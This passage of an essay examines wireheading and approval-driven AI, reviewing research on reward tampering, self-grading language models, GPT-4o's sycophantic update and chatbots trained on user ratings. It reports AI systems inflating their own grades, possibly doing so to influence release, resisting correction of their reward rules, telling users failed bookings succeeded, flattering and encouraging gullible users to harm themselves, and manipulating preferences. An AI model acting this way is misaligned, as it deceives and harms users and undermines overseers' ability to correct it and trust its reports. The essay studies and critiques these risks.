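Computer scientists have studied the second kind of wireheading mathematically. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagine an agent with a delusion box, a device that sits between the agent and the world and can change everything the agent observes, including its reward. If the world sends the observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is any rule that the agent chooses. They then ask what an ideally intelligent agent would do with the box, and the answer depends on its aim:

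- An agent that maximizes reward sets the box to show it the highest possible reward at every step.
- An agent that pursues a goal, and judges success by what it observes, sets the box to show that it has succeeded.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations sets the box to show something perfectly predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge has little use for the box, since it can't learn anything about the world from observations it has made up.

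Ring and Orseau found that if the world can damage the first agent, it ends up behaving like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because all it has left to achieve is keeping itself and the box running. It is therefore not harmless in the way that someone asleep on soma is. Similarly, the planner that altered every record in the town has £9.6 million left, and its only use for the money is to stop anyone from correcting the records.

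These agents have unlimited computing power and know exactly what the box does, so we can't infer from the proofs how a real program would behave. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built a small working version. His agent approximates AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent agent, and searches a maze for a square that dispenses reward. Another square lets it rewrite its own perceptions. The agent can plan six steps ahead. It explores normally until the second square is within that range, then stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight to the second square. After that, everything it perceives carries the maximum reward, and it does nothing useful. As in the town, the agent's behaviour changes when the shortcut comes within reach, although its aim stays the same.

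### Designs that remove the incentive

Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for agents that would leave such a square alone. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a reward, from tampering with the inputs to that rule. Suppose a robot earns a point for each happy person in its camera's view. It could change the rule to award points for chairs, or change the input by holding a photograph of a cheerful crowd in front of the camera.

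An ordinary reinforcement learner has a reason to change the rule because it maximizes

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …,

where s is the state of the world at each step and R is whatever rule is in force at that step. If it installs an easier rule at step 2, it earns more from then on. Everitt and colleagues would have the agent judge its whole plan by the rule it has now, so that it maximizes R₁(s₁) + R₁(s₂) + R₁(s₃) and so on. Present-day R₁ gives no points for chairs, so the robot gains nothing by switching to a rule that does. A father who loves his children has a similar reason to refuse a pill that would make him love gravel, however easy gravel is to look after.

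But the same father would also refuse a pill that improved his values, and this robot may resist programmers who try to correct a mistake in its rule. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if it will always follow its current rule, even if that rule changes. This variant has no reason to change the rule or to stop others from changing it.

One proposal for removing the incentive to fake the inputs is to calculate the reward from what the agent believes about the world, not directly from the camera image. A robot that holds a photograph up to its camera then gets no reward for it, because it believes that it is looking at a photograph. If the agent learns its reward rule from people's feedback, it may still be able to steer those people. A suggested remedy is to treat the feedback as evidence about a fixed target that the agent cannot influence.

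| Design | Incentive it removes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Judge all plans by the present rule | Changing the rule | The present rule is a good one, or people can still correct it |
| Calculate reward from beliefs | Faking the inputs | The agent's picture of the world is accurate, and the rule can identify happy people in it |
| Treat feedback as evidence about a fixed target | Steering the people who give feedback | The agent has the right assumptions about how feedback relates to the target |

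These solve the problem of forged records if engineers can meet the conditions, but they do nothing to prevent drugging. If the rule gives points for felt happiness and the robot correctly predicts that drugged people will feel happy, then drugging them satisfies the rule as written, without any tampering.

### Models that mark their own work

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now help judge their own answers during training, so researchers can test some of this. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a short proof. Rewards run from 0 to 1, honest work earns at most r, which is below 1, and the agent can always cheat to earn 1. Each honest step therefore earns at least 1 − r less than cheating would. If r is 0.8, the agent loses at least 0.2 with each honest step, so its best policy is to cheat every time. The proof doesn't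 account for the chance of getting caught.

They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify sentiment, do simple arithmetic and summarize news stories in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the model's reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In the second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the third, the model's reward was its own grade.

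When Llama's reward was the grade it gave its own summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95, while accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Accuracy for summaries is based on the words shared with a reference summary, so 0.20 doesn't mean that one summary in five was right. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation by subtracting accuracy from the average grade. When the grade was the reward, inflation was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for sentiment, where right answers are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still reached an accuracy of 0.75.

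Some of this inflation was plain overconfidence. On summaries, it was already about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so the reward accounts for only the remaining 0.37 or so, and part of that may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades. The models could also drift towards high grades without any plan to cheat, because training strengthens whatever earns reward. That makes the problem less sinister than the word "wireheading" suggests, but probably easier to run into by accident. Much larger models are harder to predict, and Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

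Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, asked a question closer to Huxley's. He gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In 18 of the 54 runs, he told the model to create a happier version of itself and made clear that he meant the model's happiness, not the user's.

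The models interpreted this very differently. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 declared themselves finished in all three of their runs, and the other three models never did. In one run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o moved towards prose about joy and stopped mentioning that it was an AI. GPT-5.1 wrote itself longer and longer lists of permissions, such as "Your constraints exist for good reasons, and you are allowed to relax into them." In one run, its list reached 2,813 words.

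That last sentence resembles the lessons played to sleeping Beta children in Brave New World. But the resemblance may be superficial, because the models could change only their instructions. They had no reward signal to take over and no way to alter their circumstances, so writing cheerful sentences was nearly all they could do. Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models then behaved, and nobody knows whether any of the models feels happiness that could be improved.

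Two of his other findings are more relevant to the machine's task. The models mentioned the user in 99 per cent of the prompts they wrote when asked to improve themselves, but in only 31 per cent when asked to make themselves happier, which gives some support to Hibbard's warning about machines with interests of their own. Stroganov also checked 20 of the revisions that GPT-4o had adopted as improvements. GPT-4o had recorded steady progress, but in blind comparisons it could not reliably tell any revision's answers from the earlier version's.

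### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Hibbard's main defence in 2003 was that only a stupid machine would drug people, because an intelligent one would learn that human happiness goes with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. He gave the example that he loves to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurs to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. When Yudkowsky brought up the smiling faces, Hibbard replied in 2006 that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

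Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a machine is its code, not a separate reader who can reject the code if it seems wrong. If the code gives a high value to tiny faces, the machine makes tiny faces, which is no mistake by its own standard. We call the result stupid because we measure it against what we wanted.

In *Magical Categories*, a later post, Yudkowsky also argues that examples cannot determine what we wanted. Suppose there are only ten possible pictures and people have labelled four of them as smiles or not. There are 2⁶, or 64, ways to label the other six, and all of them fit the examples. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures 256 dots wide and 256 high, so any realistic set of labels leaves almost all of them unlabelled. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a story about a program the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, which instead learned to tell cloudy days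 from sunny ones. He admits he never found the original source, and the story may be a legend.

The counting argument shows only that examples alone don't determine the answer. Training doesn't pick at random among the possibilities, and modern programs recognize smiles in new photographs very well. They are more likely to make mistakes on cases unlike any in their training data. A powerful machine searching for the highest score would favor those cases if its smile detector overrated them.

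Hibbard was right that a machine could learn why people who ask for happiness don't want paralysed faces. Present-day language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and any good one can explain this. But knowing what someone wants is different from pursuing it. People know that sex is pleasant because it led our ancestors to have children, and they use contraception anyway. Llama's results in the control condition show that it could write better summaries, but when its grade was its reward, training did nothing to favour those.

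The best course might be to use this understanding to build a machine that does what we mean, if engineers can find out how. Its target would then be our intentions rather than happiness, and it would have to decide whose intentions count. People already disagree about whether they would take a happiness pill, so they would mean different things by the same order, even if the machine understood each of them perfectly. A convinced hedonist who told it to make people happy might want it to drug them.

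### How a machine differs from a utilitarian state

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner reasons almost exactly like a follower of Bentham. Both choose the action they expect to produce the largest total of one quantity, which is reward for the learner and pleasure for the follower of Bentham. This explains why old objections to utilitarianism recur in research on AI safety.

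But Bentham values pleasure in itself, whereas reward is a number that engineers chose to represent something else. Daswani and Leike note that adding the same amount to every reward leaves a reinforcement learner with the same problem and the same best actions. By Bentham's standard, adding the same amount of pleasure to every moment of everyone's life would be a vast improvement. A utilitarian official who forged the happiness figures would know that she had failed to make people happier, but an ordinary reinforcement learner that forged its reward would have succeeded at the only thing it was built to do.

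A government is also much less single-minded than these planners. Its ministers disagree, want to be re-elected and have to live in the country they run. Some of its officials would leak the plan to forge the records, and others would resign rather than drug a town. These checks make governments inefficient, but they also protect citizens from the pursuit of whatever target the government has adopted. A machine has such checks only if someone builds them in, though its builders can test it thousands of times before giving it any power, which no constitutional convention could do with a government.

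The World State also limited soma holidays because Mustapha Mond's factories needed workers. A machine that could run the factories itself would not need human workers, and if felt happiness were its only goal, it would have no reason to end the holidays.

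## Do AI systems trained on people's approval already produce induced satisfaction?

Developers already train chatbots partly on whether people like their answers. Someone can like an answer that neither makes them happier nor improves their life. If a chatbot can earn approval without helping its users, training will sometimes favour answers that please people without solving their problems, which would be induced satisfaction on a small scale.

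### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses ratings to train its models. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and first trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then gives the model a prompt, scores its answers, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe, and pleases users.

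Developers usually pay annotators to rate answers. Firms increasingly want ratings from users as well, because users rate answers for free and training on what they like may keep them coming back (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a business plan that won't work, and an honest answer scores 0.8 on the developer's main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. How much each signal counts can decide which answer training favors.

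| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

At the higher weight, training favours flattery, although nobody asked for it and the main signal still prefers honesty.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Something like this probably happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people used it each week. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

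The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment. It reported no test that removed one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

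The tests before release also relied heavily on approval. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too much. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

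OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when users seemed happy. It also promised to listen more to its expert testers and to let volunteers try some models early. These changes are sensible because they add judgements that don't depend on whether an answer pleased someone.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and made another, less reassuring promise to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Bill Hibbard gave up a similar target because his machine could have met it by making people easier to satisfy. A chatbot has far less power to do that, but a user could enjoy a year of flattery and still be satisfied at the end of it.

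### What flattery does to people

We can't tell from the GPT-4o episode whether flattery harmed anyone. The best experiments on that question come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that eleven models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

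The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that took their side, and the others to a version that didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again.

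The effects were larger when people read about an imaginary dispute and a single reply. They also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

These figures probably overstate what flattery does on its own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiments therefore compare flattery with disapproval, and some of the gap may come from people who felt chastened. They also report that the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, so some participants may have been in the right, in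 which case the flattering chatbot gave them the correct answer.

The researchers also measured intentions right after one conversation, so we don't know who later apologized or whether it helped. Still, a woman who is wrongly persuaded that she owes her sister nothing feels better about their quarrel while it continues. Because the chatbot has changed her beliefs, her case is closer to the deceived husband's than to the soma user's.

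### When only a few users reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to give dangerous advice even when most users would rate such advice badly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and used the new version in the next round.

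They tried four situations:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the chatbot after acting on its advice.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

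Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, encouraged drug use and agreed with extreme political opinions.

The researchers then changed the therapy case so that only 2 per cent of users would reward harmful encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The model learned to recognize them and give them this encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. A survey of average satisfaction would not reveal the problem either, because the users who got harmful encouragement were pleased with it and everyone else got good advice.

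Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy case, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When another model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk people out of travelling. The researchers also let one model write out its reasoning before it answered, and it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though this reasoning may not reveal how a model reaches an answer.

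The users were other language models that the researchers had instructed to reward bad advice, so nobody was harmed. The experiment shows that training can find such users if they exist, but it didn't measure how many real people are like them, or how often those people press the thumbs-up button after advice that hurts them.

### Changing what people want

A system can also gain approval by changing its users' tastes. Researchers first studied this in recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or news story. In 2021 Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh called the problem "user tampering". They simulated a recommender trained to maximize clicks over a long period. It learned to polarize its simulated users with early political recommendations so that they would click on later ones more reliably.

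A system that maximizes clicks can gain by narrowing a reader's tastes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader with broad tastes clicks on 60 per cent of the stories she is shown. Over ten visits, with one story each, that gives an average of 6 clicks. If the system instead shows her angry partisan stories, she clicks on only 30 per cent of them for the first three visits, but by then her tastes have narrowed and she clicks on 90 per cent of them. That gives 3 × 0.3 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.2 clicks. A system that maximized only the next click would not show her the angry stories, because at first she clicks on them less often, so planning ahead makes this problem worse.

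Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022. Before releasing a recommender, designers would use past data to predict how it would change people's preferences, then penalize it for shifting those preferences outside a range considered safe. That range could be based on how preferences would have developed without the recommender. In simulations, this method avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged.

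However, it is hard to say which changes are safe. A recommender that introduces a teenager to jazz changes her tastes, and she may be glad of it for life. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a system's goal when the system can influence what people want. Each either allowed influence that seems objectionable or made the system too cautious to be useful. Parfit's injection raised the same difficulty for desire theories, and engineers can't avoid it by asking users afterwards whether they are satisfied.

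Evidence from real users is more reassuring. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment that replaced Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. Although these users spent much less time on the platforms, their political attitudes and polarization did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, but the result makes it unlikely that ranked feeds reshape adults' politics as quickly as the simulations might suggest. If feeds do shape people over years, nobody chooses the result, and Skinner thought this kind of unplanned control was worse than planning.

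### Wanting company more and liking it less

Researchers can test this more directly with chatbots that act like friends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted one model's internal workings in small steps to make warmer and colder versions. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to a version once and answered questions a month later.

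At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, and people never found the warm versions more helpful. But those with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking fits these results well, though most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Four weeks of conversation did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health.

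These results give companies a practical reason not to choose a personality based on ratings of one conversation, because they would overestimate how much people would enjoy it a month later. People also preferred moderate warmth to the most extreme version.

Another four-week study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 2025), measured loneliness in 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

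Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the study. But the researchers did not control how long people talked, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The randomized comparisons don't support the simple view that friendly chatbots are harmful. At the same level of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that people who were already dependent on the chatbot became less dependent with the expressive voice than with text.

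Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That is a third of the average benefit of antidepressants over placebo, though on a different measure. The difference was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, among the 442 people who answered the last survey.

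Flattery and companionship probably don't explain this result, because 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Some said that when they didn't have it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot can therefore make someone a little lonelier just by being useful, because they ask other people for help less often.

Evidence of lasting benefit from companion chatbots is thin. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness over a week. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and people whose lives were getting worse may have kept their companions for that reason. The most encouraging result comes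 from a 2025 trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating problems improved more after four weeks with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did, and were still doing better a month later. Its makers trained that chatbot on conversations written to follow established therapy, so it did not learn mainly from people's approval.

### How close is this to soma?

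Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in the emotional state of people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks. If ChatGPT worked like soma, those people should have felt worse. The warm chatbots in the British trial made people want more conversation but didn't improve their psychological health. Soma reliably makes people happy, but on present evidence these systems are better at winning approval and repeat visits than at doing that.

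The politics also differ from those of Brave New World. Nobody makes people use a chatbot, and a user who dislikes one can switch to another or ask a friend. The firms want customers and revenue, and no authority is using their products to maximize happiness. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, which the World State would have had no reason to do.

Competition is only a partial safeguard. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that took their side, so a rival that told them hard truths might lose them. If competing firms all train on the same kind of approval, they could all end up with chatbots that flatter users. Users' freedom to leave helps most when they can tell something is wrong, and a person whose chatbot has persuaded her that she won an argument has no reason to look for better advice.

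These findings support the part of the objection about putting step 2 into practice. OpenAI's experience suggests that if a government tried to maximize happiness, both its policies and its checks on them could drift towards whatever raised the official score.

The findings don't support step 3, because none of these systems has produced much contentment, let alone more than any other policy would. The findings also give no reason to think that something besides happiness matters. A hedonist can condemn a flattering chatbot because it can make people less happy overall. A user who is told she was right may enjoy the evening, never apologize to her sister, and lose years of pleasant company. Flattery would challenge hedonism only if it made people happier for the rest of their lives.
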